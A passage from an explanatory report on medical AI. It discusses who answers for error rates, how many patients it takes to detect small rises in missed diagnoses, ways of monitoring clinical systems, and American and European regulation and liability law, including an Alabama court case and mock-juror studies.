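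Answering for an error rate means showing that the rate is acceptable compared with the alternatives, noticing if it changes, and looking after the patients whom the errors harm. It does not require accepting blame for every error. If radiologists alone would have missed 1,500 cancers, the health service can defend missing 1,200. It might even be able to defend 1,260 if the update also spared 20,000 people a false alarm, but it has no defence if it never measured either figure.

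This view handles the national case better than the others because it places responsibility with somebody who could have prevented the increase. It is less useful to the patient with the missed tumour. Hers may have been one of 1,200 expected misses, but she will want to know why nobody acted on the shadow, and she needs the radiologist and the developer to help answer that. The view therefore works best alongside shared responsibility, with the health service answering for the rate and each party for its own part in the individual case.

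The same principle should apply to a decision not to use a system. If a hospital's clinicians err in 10% of cases and a system with a proven error rate of 5% is available, the hospital is responsible for the errors it could have avoided. Otherwise it could escape responsibility by never changing anything. It may have good reasons to wait, since adopting a system takes money, training and paperwork. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (2026) mentions that Britain's National Health Service has identified at least 29 compliance steps for deploying AI.

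A hospital is responsible only for what it knew or should have found out. If a developer conceals that its program performs poorly in young patients, responsibility for those errors shifts to the developer. A doctor who consults a chatbot on her own initiative makes a choice that a hospital would normally make after looking at the evidence, so she is responsible for choosing the system as well as for her decision about the patient.

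## Detecting harm that no single clinician can see

A hospital is responsible for an error rate that it should have detected, so it matters how hard error rates are to detect. A clinician may learn that she missed an obvious tumour when the patient comes back a year later. But she can't learn from individual cases that the share of tumours missed has risen from 10% to 12%, because the extra missed tumours look just like the others. To detect the rise, somebody has to count missed tumours across a surprisingly large number of patients.

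### How many patients it takes

Suppose a hospital compares patients from before a software update with patients from after it. Let p₁ and p₂ be the true shares of diagnoses missed in the two groups. The number of patients needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5%, so if nothing has changed, the comparison will wrongly show a difference one time in 20. The 0.84 corresponds to a power of 80%, so the comparison will detect a real change of this size four times in five. With rates of 10% and 12%, the term in square brackets is 0.1956 and the squared difference is 0.0004, so n is about 3,840. All of these patients must have the disease, because a cancer can be missed only in someone who has one.

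Since the formula squares the difference, a change half as large takes about four times as many patients:

| Change in the rate | Patients needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | 200 |
| 10% to 12% | 3,840 |
| 10% to 11% | 14,700 |
| 2% to 1% | 2,300 |
| 0.4% to 0.3% | 54,700 |

The forty hospitals with the imaginary scan reader treat 1,000 patients with lung cancer a year, or 25 each. If five specialists at each hospital share these patients, the time it takes to see 3,840 of them depends on who is counting:

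| | Lung cancers a year | Time to reach 3,840 |
|---|---|---|
| One specialist | 5 | 770 years |
| One hospital | 25 | 150 years |
| All forty hospitals | 1,000 | 3.8 years |
| A developer supplying 400 such hospitals | 10,000 | 4.6 months |

The comparison takes this long before the update and again after it.

Harm is even harder to detect when the outcome is rare. The trial of AI Consult at Penda's Kenyan clinics aimed to enrol 9,000 patients, enough to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%. This is more than one would expect from the table, partly because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes. Each patient therefore adds less information, and the researchers multiplied the number by 1.5 to allow for this. In WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians*, Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's researchers, estimates that detecting a meaningful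 difference would take about 139,000 people.

Agweyu and colleagues likewise report that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events. If 0.4% of patients die or go into hospital without the tool and 0.3% do so with it, the formula gives a total of about 109,000 patients across the two groups, before allowing for patients who share a clinician. The researchers decided not to extend the trial. A clinician who saw six patients an hour for 1,800 hours a year would need almost 13 years to see 139,000 patients, and she would have no comparison group.

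### Who should look

A single clinician has no means of noticing a small increase in harm, so she cannot have a duty to notice it. She can report the failures she sees and record when she overrides the system, but the duty to look for small increases in harm has to fall on the developers, hospitals and regulators, who hold data on many patients and who decided to sell, install or authorise the system.

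One objection is that hospitals lack the staff for this work and developers lack data on patients' outcomes. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor performance, because flaws in "black box" systems are hard to identify. But a developer may know only that its program rated a scan as clear. If a biopsy later proves the program wrong, the result is in a hospital's records, often at a different hospital from the one that did the scan.

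Both halves of the objection are true, but they support sharing the work. Hospitals can report what eventually happened to patients, and the developer can do the counting. The burden on each hospital can be small, since collecting 3,840 lung cancers from 400 hospitals requires an average of fewer than ten from each. A regulator still has to require the exchange and check the results, because a developer has a financial interest in not finding a problem.

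Hospitals can't leave all the monitoring to the developer, however, because pooled data can hide a failure at one hospital. Suppose the program misses half of all lung cancers at one hospital with an unusual scanner. That is ten more missed cancers a year, which raises the miss rate across all 400 hospitals only from 10% to 10.1%. To detect such a large change in its own data, the hospital needs only about 20 cancers from before the problem began and 20 from after, so it could find the problem within a year. Each hospital is therefore better placed than the developer to find large changes that affect only its own patients, though the developer is still better placed to find small changes that affect every hospital.

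Looking in more places also produces more false alarms. A developer that checks 20 groups of patients every month at the 5% significance level should expect about one alarm a month even if nothing has changed. If it uses a stricter level, it needs more patients to detect the same harm. One solution is to check new data from the same group before concluding that the first alarm reflects real harm.

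### Ways of looking, and what each can miss

Before using a system, a hospital can run it silently on real patients, without showing clinicians the results. Researchers near Boston tested Epic's sepsis model this way. Lenz lists silent running, or "shadow deployment", among the methods the FDA is considering for testing generative AI devices before approval. Silent running can reveal that a threshold is wrong for the hospital's patients before anyone acts on it. It also avoids self-fulfilling predictions, because the system's output can't affect anyone's treatment.

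Silent running is especially useful for comparing two versions of a program, because both can assess the same patients. In the earlier example of a national screening programme, an update raised the share of cancers missed from 20% to 21%. Researchers comparing women screened before the update with women screened after it would need about 25,600 cancers in each group to detect this change, more than the whole programme finds and misses in four years. If both versions instead read the same scans, and the new version alone missed 2% of the cancers while the old version alone missed 1%, about 2,350 cancers would be enough, because the cases on which the versions agree would add no noise to the comparison.

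But silent running can't show how clinicians will respond to the output, and they may dismiss correct warnings or accept false ones. It is also a weak test of a treatment-selection system, because no patient receives a treatment on its advice. And it may be too short to catch an occasional fault.

In a staged rollout, a few hospitals adopt the system first and the others follow if nothing goes wrong. Suppose an update makes the system miss 50% of lung cancers instead of 10%. Across 400 hospitals, this would cause 1,000 more missed cancers in three months. If only 20 hospitals had the update and they found the fault within that time, the update would cause 50 more.

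Those 20 hospitals see only about 125 lung cancers in three months, though. Even a comparison with all the other hospitals would reliably detect a rise from 10% only if it reached about 20%. A rise to 12% would probably go unnoticed, and every hospital would get the update. Choosing the first hospitals at random also matters, because volunteers may be better prepared. The first results can also be too pessimistic. At Penda, treatment errors fell only slightly until the company had changed the software and coached its staff.

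Randomly withholding a system from some patients is the best way to find out whether it changes outcomes. Agweyu and colleagues did this by switching AI Consult on for some clinicians' accounts and off for others'. They randomised clinicians instead of patients because a clinician who used the tool with one patient could apply what she learned to the next, even with the tool off.

A configuration error briefly gave some clinicians in the comparison group access to the tool, and 306 patients saw clinicians from both groups. The researchers corrected the error and excluded those patients, but clinicians in the two groups could still exchange advice. Such mixing makes the groups more alike, which can hide harm as well as benefit.

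Withholding a system from some patients is hard to call unfair while nobody knows whether it helps, and a hospital can also keep the group without it small. If the hospital withholds the system from one patient in ten, a study needs about 2,000 ill patients without it and 18,000 with it to detect a difference between 10% and 12%. Equal groups would need fewer patients in total, 3,840 in each, but more of them would go without the system.

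Random withholding can still miss important harms. The Kenyan researchers followed patients for 14 days, which is too short to discover most missed cancers. If clinicians have lost skill by relying on a system, they will do worse without it, so the comparison will make the system look better than it is. If the system's false alarms take up scanner time, patients in both groups wait longer, so the comparison won't show the delay.

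Hospitals can also track how often clinicians override a system, which software can easily record automatically. But the number is hard to interpret without knowing who was right. In the Kenyan trial, clinicians seldom followed AI Consult's red warnings in full, and in 23.2% of cases they did not follow them at all. Yet the expert panel rated 92% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and thought the clinicians' response was justified in only 28.4% of cases. The frequent departures from the advice in this trial were therefore not good evidence against the tool.

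The number of overrides can also change little while a system gets worse. In the earlier example, a system erred in 500 of 10,000 cases, and a clinician overrode 40% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones, or 675 answers in all. If an update raises the errors to 700 and she overrides at the same rates, she will override 745 answers. Errors will have risen by 40%, but overrides by only about 10%. The count also leaves out errors that clinicians accept, so a hospital needs to check a random sample of accepted answers as well.

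Incident reports work best for failures that are sudden, severe or plainly absurd, such as a tenfold overdose. No other method is quicker for these, because a single report can expose the fault. But clinicians can report only what they recognise as a failure of the system. The QRISK2 fault went unnoticed for about seven years because a slightly wrong score looks like any other score. Reports also don't show how many patients used the system safely, so an increase in reports may mean only that more hospitals have bought it.

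Developers can rerun a fixed set of test cases at regular intervals. This quickly reveals changes in the program, but not changes in the patients or in how clinicians use the program. A fixed test may also measure something narrower than medical ability. Handler describes an experiment in which researchers altered multiple-choice questions so that the correct answer became "none of the other answers". The questions still required the same medical reasoning, but the accuracy of leading models fell sharply, in some cases by more than a third.

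Monitoring matters more when little is known about a system beforehand. Handler reports that a review of more than 500 studies of medical AI found that only 5% used real patient data. Lunde's search found no study of patient outcomes for most of the devices the FDA has cleared.

### American rules

Some software that influences American doctors is outside the FDA's monitoring rules. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance issued in January, explains which programs are not legally medical devices. These programs do not have to meet the agency's device requirements before or after they go on sale, according to Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Software for patients or their carers can still count as a device.

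The January guidance also relaxed the FDA's treatment of programs that give a doctor a single recommendation instead of a list. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against these programs when only one option is "clinically appropriate", a term the agency does not define.

The exemption relies on a requirement that professionals be able to review the basis for a program's recommendations. That sensibly protects against a bad recommendation for one patient, but it doesn't protect against a small increase in errors across many patients, because even a doctor who reviews every recommendation carefully sees too few patients to notice the increase.

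The rules for generative AI that does count as a device are still undecided. In September 2025, the FDA asked how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use and what should trigger a reassessment, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in return for strong monitoring afterwards, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The agency also asks how manufacturers can detect and respond to changes in an underlying model that another company supplies.

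Lenz says the paper's suggestions for monitoring include periodic testing, clinicians' review of samples and checks for declining performance. She notes that some of these may require new legal powers, and that the FDA has in practice been reluctant to accept less certainty before approval. Comments closed on 19 October, and Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years.

Whether a regulator should accept some uncertainty about a system at the start depends on how quickly monitoring would reveal harm. The regulator can reasonably do so for a diagnosis system that has many users and whose errors come to light within weeks. The case is much weaker for a treatment-selection system that might slightly raise the risk of death, because more than 100,000 patients might use it before anyone could detect the increase.

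AdvaMed, the American device makers' trade group, wants the FDA to keep its current approach to evaluating generative AI devices. Bettelheim reports that the group also opposes monitoring that adds burdens regardless of a product's risk. That objection is fair up to a point, since a program that drafts appointment letters doesn't need the same scrutiny as one that chooses doses. But risk should include the number of patients affected as well as the danger to each, and neither of the FDA's two proposed scales accounts for that number.

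Regulators elsewhere may have no role. Kenya's device regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its remit, so the evidence on the tool's safety comes from Penda and the researchers who chose to study it.

### European rules

The European Union has stricter rules, but they don't fully apply yet. Its AI Act counts an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and must be assessed by an outside body under device law. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that this covers the vast majority of medical AI devices. Their manufacturers will have to manage risks, control data quality, keep logs, provide for human oversight and monitor the devices after they go on sale.

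These duties were due to start for medical devices on 2 August 2027, but an amendment to the AI Act postponed them to 2 August 2028. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026). One reason for the delay was that the technical standards for meeting the duties were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one of these standards as published.

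Many systems may escape the duties for longer. Soares (2026) explains in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that systems already on the market when the rules start need not comply unless the developer significantly modifies them. Those intended for public authorities have until the end of 2030. Critics fear that companies will hurry to release their riskiest products before the rules start. The exception could also discourage developers from making major improvements to old systems, since doing so would bring those systems under the Act.

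European device law already requires manufacturers to monitor medical AI products after sale. The *AI Digital Health Newsletter* from MedTech Europe, an industry group, argues that this law is strict enough, and that a second set of duties adds work and delays patients' access to new technology without making devices safer. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) opposed a proposal to take medical devices out of the AI Act's main regime, because they would still be called high-risk but would lose the protections attached to that label. The final law kept them in the regime but allows the European Commission to limit requirements that device law already covers.

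The debate has since moved to reforming device law. On 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's health committee backed removing the duplicated requirements and asked the Commission to propose rules tailored to medical AI, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The committee's position is not yet law. Removing real duplication need not weaken monitoring, but much depends on whether the tailored rules require manufacturers to collect outcome data or only to keep documents.

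Under the Commission's proposed reform, as described in AboutPharma's *Regolamenti dispositivi*, certificates would no longer expire after a fixed period, and inspectors would normally visit every two years unless warning signs appeared. Some software that informs care in non-serious situations would move to the lowest risk class, where manufacturers certify their own products. It would probably also stop being high-risk under the AI Act, since that status depends on an outside assessment. Manufacturers would still have to monitor it.

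Some faults produce warning signs, such as a burst of complaints after an update, and inspecting in response to those signs is an efficient way to find them. But a rise in missed diagnoses from 10% to 12% produces no warning sign until somebody has collected the outcomes of several thousand patients, so a system of this kind needs a rule requiring someone to do so.

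## Who is legally liable

Like monitoring rules, the threat of having to pay for harm can make companies and hospitals look for it. Liability law determines who compensates an injured patient, which is a separate question from who is morally to blame. For example, a hospital usually has to pay for its employees' mistakes even if its managers did nothing wrong.

Courts have had little chance to apply liability law to medical AI. Richard Anderson, who runs the largest doctor-owned malpractice insurer in the United States, has seen almost no lawsuits related to AI, according to KevinMD's *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law* (2026). When such cases arrive, courts will mostly rely on the older law of negligence and product liability.

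### One missed tumour, two kinds of claim

A patient who sues for negligence must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, breached it by being less careful than a reasonably competent person would have been, and injured her as a result. In American and English courts, she must show that each is more likely than not to be true.

Suppose the patient in the earlier example sues the radiologist who wondered about a faint shadow but deferred to a program that had rated the scan as clear. The radiologist clearly owed her a duty of care. Whether the radiologist breached it depends on what a reasonably careful radiologist would have done about the shadow. An American jury would decide this after hearing experts hired by each side, while a German court would rely heavily on its own independent expert, as *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*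 explains. The program's good record on similar scans would help the radiologist's defence, but the defence would probably fail if the tumour was obvious.

The patient also has to prove that the delay made a difference, because the radiologist did not cause the tumour. Suppose treatment cures 70% of such patients if it starts at the time of the scan but only 30% if it starts a year later, and this patient is now dying. A court would probably find that prompt treatment would have saved her. If the figures were 45% and 25%, she would lose, because she would probably have died even with prompt treatment.

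In Gregg v Scott, a doctor wrongly told Mr Gregg that a lump under his arm was harmless. The delay in treatment cut his chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%. He lost his case in 2005 in the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court.

The patient could also sue the hospital for choosing or monitoring the program carelessly, or the developer for testing it carelessly. But most of the evidence about testing is in the developer's files.

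Under product liability law, a manufacturer is liable for an injury caused by a defect in its product, even if it took every reasonable precaution. The patient still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her injury. A kettle that gives people electric shocks is plainly defective, but a program that misses a tumour may not be, because no program or radiologist finds them all. If the developer said that its program finds 80% of tumours and it does, a single missed tumour is weak evidence of a defect. Her claim would be stronger if the program missed every tumour of a type it was supposed to find, or if an earlier version would have found hers.

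### Why a small rise in risk rarely wins a case

In the earlier example of a national screening programme, a software update raised the number of missed cancers from 1,200 to 1,260 a year. Suppose all 1,260 patients sue over the update. For each of them, the court has to decide whether the update was probably the reason that her cancer went undetected. If the only evidence is the totals, the answer is no every time:

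| Cancers missed before the update | Cancers missed after it | Extra misses | Chance that the update caused a given miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 1,260 | 60 | 5% |
| 1,200 | 1,800 | 600 | 33% |
| 1,200 | 2,500 | 1,300 | 52% |

The table assumes that the update found no cancers that the old version would have missed. On that assumption, patients could win a claim using the totals alone only if the update more than doubled the number of missed cancers. If the increase were smaller, a court could be certain that the update had harmed hundreds of people and still reject every claim.

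Better evidence may exist for a diagnosis system. In the earlier comparison of the two versions, 2% of the 6,000 cancers were missed only by the new one. If the developer kept the old version, running it on the 1,260 scans would identify the 120 patients whose cancers it would have flagged. Those patients would still have to prove that a radiologist would have acted on the flag, that earlier treatment would probably have helped, and that the update was defective or carelessly tested.

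A treatment-selection system makes it much harder to prove what caused a patient's death. Suppose an update to a dosing program raises deaths from 2,000 to 2,200 per 100,000 patients. Rerunning the old version can show that a patient would have received a different dose, but not that she would have survived on it. Each family would probably lose a lawsuit unless the changed doses more than doubled the death rate among the patients who received them.

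Courts could instead award damages in proportion to the probability that the update caused the miss. The developer would pay each of the 1,260 patients about 5% of her loss, which would cost it as much as paying 60 patients in full and give it the same reason to test updates. Some American states already allow patients to claim for a lost chance of recovery. But 1,200 patients would receive money for misses that would have happened anyway, while the other 60 would receive only about 5% of what they had lost. A regulator can act on the 60 extra misses without knowing which patients they affected, so regulation suits this kind of harm better than lawsuits do.

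### A death in Alabama

One of the few relevant court decisions is the Supreme Court of Alabama's May 2023 opinion in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*. In 2015 Joshua Sampson, aged 29, went to a clinic for a heart check because his father had died of a congenital heart defect. The clinic used a screening program licensed from HeartWise. Clinic staff carried out up to 31 tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise, whose software compared them with set protocols and labelled each one normal or abnormal.

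The report listed the measurements from Sampson's heart ultrasound as normal. One of the clinic's doctors later testified that nobody had interpreted the actual images. According to Sampson's mother, a nurse practitioner in effect told him he was healthy. He died 17 days later of a congenital disease of the heart muscle.

His widow sued HeartWise, the clinic and two of its doctors, and the trial court ruled for all of them without a trial. The Supreme Court upheld the ruling that HeartWise was not liable for negligence. Bettelheim attributes this to the licensing agreement, which left final decisions about patients to the clinic. The way the widow framed her claim also mattered. She accused HeartWise of failing to read tests correctly and diagnose her husband, which was the doctors' responsibility. The court accepted that HeartWise was responsible for entering the data correctly and for the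 accuracy of its protocols, but she had not alleged a fault in either or produced evidence of one.

She had also never alleged in her complaint that the program was badly designed, and her experts did not say it was. Her cardiologist testified that the program was meant for people in their fifties, and blamed the clinic for using it on a 29-year-old man.

The Supreme Court revived one claim against HeartWise, that its advertising was fraudulent, because there was evidence that the Sampsons had relied on its website. It also revived the negligence claims against the clinic and doctors, which they had never asked the trial court to dismiss, and sent the case back.

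The decision therefore doesn't mean that a developer can avoid liability just by stating in a contract that doctors decide. A patient who showed that the software had mislabelled a result might have won. HeartWise compared its program to an X-ray, which a doctor orders and interprets. The comparison is reasonable for software that sorts measurements, but weaker for a program that labels a scan clear for a radiologist without giving reasons.

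### How mock jurors judge a doctor who disagrees with AI

Because there have been so few real cases, researchers have studied hypothetical ones. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a study in *NEJM AI* in which Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues presented two such cases to mock jurors. In one, a radiologist missed a brain bleed on a CT scan and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, a radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died. When an AI system had flagged the abnormality, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient in the first case and 78.7% in the second. Both percentages were lower when the AI, like the radiologist, had found nothing wrong.

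It is reasonable to judge a doctor more harshly for ignoring a correct warning than for missing something without one, but how much more harshly should depend on how often the warnings are correct. In the earlier screening example, about 11 of every 12 alarms were false. A radiologist who dismisses an alarm from such a system is usually right, but the patients who sue are the ones whose alarm was correct. Fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they knew the AI's error rate, which suggests that some had assumed the AI was nearly always right.

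The researchers then tested whether the radiologist's way of working mattered. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a 50-year-old who came to an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms. The AI correctly flagged a brain bleed, but the radiologist saw none, and the patient received a drug that makes bleeding worse. Half of the participants, chosen at random, read that the radiologist had examined the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. The others read that the radiologist had examined it both before and after:

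| | Sided with the patient | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One reading, after the AI's result | 106 of 142 | 74.7% |
| Two readings, before and after it | 74 of 140 | 52.9% |

Having the radiologist read the images twice reduced the share of jurors who sided with the patient by about 22 percentage points, although the mistake and the injury were the same. The experiment can't show whether jurors valued the second look or the independent opinion the radiologist had formed first. AJMC (2026) points out that it also doesn't show whether reading twice would protect a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality too.

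Reading scans twice takes time, and Bernstein acknowledged to AJMC that radiology practices face a trade-off. A second reading may not help patients either, since doctors in the trial by Everett and colleagues did better on final diagnoses and next steps when they saw the AI's analysis first. The procedure that best protects a doctor legally could therefore be worse for her patients.

For treatment decisions, the evidence is less worrying for doctors. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* used the case of a woman with ovarian cancer who was harmed after chemotherapy. American lay people rated how reasonable her doctor's decision was, from 1 to 7:

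| | Doctor accepted the AI's advice | Doctor rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended the standard dose | 5.45 | 4.74 |
| AI recommended a non-standard dose | 5.16 | 5.03 |

Richard Anderson warns that a doctor who departs from standard care on an AI's advice is taking a legal risk. These ratings only slightly support that warning. The lowest-rated doctor had rejected both the AI's advice and standard care, and even that doctor scored above the middle of the scale.

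These participants judged short written cases, whereas real jurors hear witnesses and argue with one another, so the percentages are poor predictors of actual verdicts. Most malpractice cases also settle out of court, as Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* notes. But lawyers negotiate settlements with a possible verdict in mind, so jurors' attitudes can affect cases that never reach a jury.

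### Why such verdicts encourage extra tests

Suppose a radiologist examines 1,000 flagged scans and concludes that each has a one in 1,000 chance of showing cancer. If she dismisses all the flags, she will miss about one cancer. A successful claim might cost her malpractice insurer about $344,000, the average payment in American radiology cases since 2010 according to AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs*. If she instead orders a $300 follow-up scan for each patient, patients and health insurers pay the $300,000 total. The 999 patients without cancer are unlikely to sue her over an unnecessary scan.

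The radiologist therefore has a reason to order the scans even if they do patients more harm than good. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, told Penn State that the serious consequences of wrongly disagreeing with AI discourage radiologists from disagreeing at all. Patients then face the anxiety and discomfort of further tests, and everyone pays more for health care.

The pressure is greater when the warning stays on file. *Radiologist burnout* mentions that some institutions permanently store the AI's findings with the images, so a patient's lawyer could easily find a flag that the radiologist had dismissed. Hospitals need these records to find out how often the system is right, so deleting them would be a bad solution. A better one is to record the radiologist's reason for dismissing the flag and keep figures on the system's false alarms, which her lawyer could show to a jury.

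### The clinician as a liability sink

A liability sink is a person who bears the legal blame for a system's failures despite having little control over it. Medical Protection, a British not-for-profit organisation that supports doctors in legal disputes, used the term in a June 2026 paper calling for law reform. The paper, quoted in *Doctors, Bots And The Buck* (Phillips, 2026), argues that clinicians risk a legal claim whether they reject a correct output or follow a wrong one.

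Bettelheim cites Johns Hopkins researchers who found that people consistently saw physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators, because people assume that whoever operates a technology controls it. Radiologists are divided. In a European survey described in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to be legally responsible for harm involving AI, and another 41% favoured sharing responsibility with the manufacturer.

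But perceptions of liability may differ from court verdicts, and there have been so few lawsuits that the liability sink is still mostly a prediction. Doctors' organisations also have an interest in reducing their members' liability. Their argument is strongest where doctors have the least control, such as when a hospital requires them to use a system or when a triage program misjudges a patient without their knowledge.

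### What American doctors want, and who objects

In a framework dated 13 October 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) proposes assigning accountability for AI that performs clinical functions according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm (Kallur, *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*). A brief the AMA published later that month gives doctors, developers and health care organisations separate responsibilities (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AMA also targets vendors' indemnification clauses. Such a clause can oblige one party to a contract to pay for claims against the other, so a hospital could have to pay for a claim even when a court holds the developer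 liable.

In November the AMA's delegates adopted a broader policy. Bettelheim reports that it calls for laws to protect doctors when an AI product injures a patient despite being used as intended, and to require AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. Organisations that make doctors use a particular product would be responsible for harmful errors that result. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that the policy would also protect doctors who decline to use an AI tool or follow its advice.

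A law protecting doctors who reject AI advice would reduce the pressure to order needless scans. But read literally, it could protect a radiologist who dismissed a correct warning without looking at the image. Under a narrower law, disagreeing with AI would not in itself be evidence of negligence, and juries would decide whether the radiologist examined the scan with reasonable care.

Protecting doctors who follow AI advice could also leave some injured patients without compensation. If the program in the missed-tumour case was defective, the developer would pay instead of the radiologist. But if the program was known to miss 20% of tumours and this was one of them, there may be no defect. The patient could then get nothing from either the developer or the radiologist, even if the radiologist had been careless about the shadow.

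Hospitals object to being liable for AI systems they cannot inspect. *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, who describes a "standoff" between hospitals and the leading AI companies over who will control AI agents and be responsible for them. Anderson says that in most US states, health care providers are liable when something goes wrong with an AI tool they are using. Hospitals also fear that agents could act outside protected systems and expose patients' records.

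A developer can object that it doesn't control how doctors use its product, which was essentially HeartWise's defence. It can also object to the cost. Suppose the developer of the national screening program had to pay $344,000 for each of the 1,200 cancers the program missed in a year. The total would be about $413 million, or $413 for each of the million people screened. The program might disappear from the market even though radiologists alone would have missed 1,500 cancers.

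This is a good argument against making developers pay for every error, but product liability covers only defects. If the developer had to pay only for the 60 extra misses caused by a faulty update, it would pay about $21 per person screened, which it could avoid by testing the update first. The objection about control is also weaker when the software fails in a way the doctor could not detect.

### Britain and the European Union

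In England and Wales, a patient injured by software may be unable to claim under product liability law. Courts have held that software is not a "product" under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, and Medical Protection wants Parliament to close this gap. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which issues statements on how English law applies to new technology, consulted on AI liability earlier in 2026. Phillips reports its draft view that the Act would cover AI built into a physical product, such as a smart fridge, but generally not AI sold on its own. A program that reads scans could fall under the Act if it came inside a scanner, but not if the hospital had downloaded it. This distinction is hard to defend, because the harm to the patient would be the same.

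The taskforce's draft also gives a reason not to rely on product liability alone. Negligence law lets a court examine the conduct of everyone involved, including the hospital that bought the system and the company that made claims about it, and hold both responsible. Phillips agrees that this flexibility is valuable, but says that without earlier cases nobody knows what standard of care to expect. Guidance from professional bodies could help, because courts take it into account. She also notes that a patient may struggle to recover money from an AI company that is abroad or insolvent.

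The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that go on sale after that date, and makes manufacturers liable for defects introduced by updates under their control. Courts will be able to order a company to disclose relevant evidence. They will also be able to presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that her claim is likely to be true.

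These rules would considerably help the patient with the missed tumour, because she wouldn't have to prove that the developer was careless and could ask for the test results comparing the update with the old version. The rules would not help 1,260 patients whose only evidence was a 5% chance that the update was to blame, because the presumption still requires a likely connection.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to make claims such as negligence easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025, as Popa, Gîndac and colleagues (2026) note in *Clinical AI Liability Literacy, Disclosure Confidence, and Adoption Readiness*. Those claims still depend on national law. Many of the people the rules affect are unfamiliar with them. When Popa and colleagues tested 109 Romanian health care professionals on liability for AI errors, the average score was 11.6 out of 20.

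### When the company carries malpractice insurance

If a system acts without a clinician, there may be no doctor to sue. Doctronic, whose AI system renews prescriptions in a Utah pilot, has obtained malpractice insurance, which doctors normally carry. Tanner reports that Utah was considering shared liability. Brian Anderson thinks the insurance may be a sign that technology companies are beginning to accept some responsibility, particularly for systems that act with little supervision.

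Insurance helps patients by making it more likely that the company can pay. It doesn't determine who is liable, since an insurer normally pays only if the company is legally responsible or agrees to settle. It also doesn't satisfy critics who doubt that the system is safe. In April 2026 the 11 doctors on Utah's medical licensing board urged the state to suspend the experiment immediately, complaining that nobody had consulted them before it began (Axios, *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions*, 2026).

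An insurer that expects to pay for harmful renewals has a reason to ask how Doctronic tests its system, and to charge more if claims increase. This scrutiny and pricing work best for obvious errors, such as renewing a drug despite a patient's known allergy. If the system slightly raised the risk of stroke among thousands of patients, few of those who had a stroke would suspect the renewal and fewer could prove that it was the cause, so the insurer might never receive a claim.
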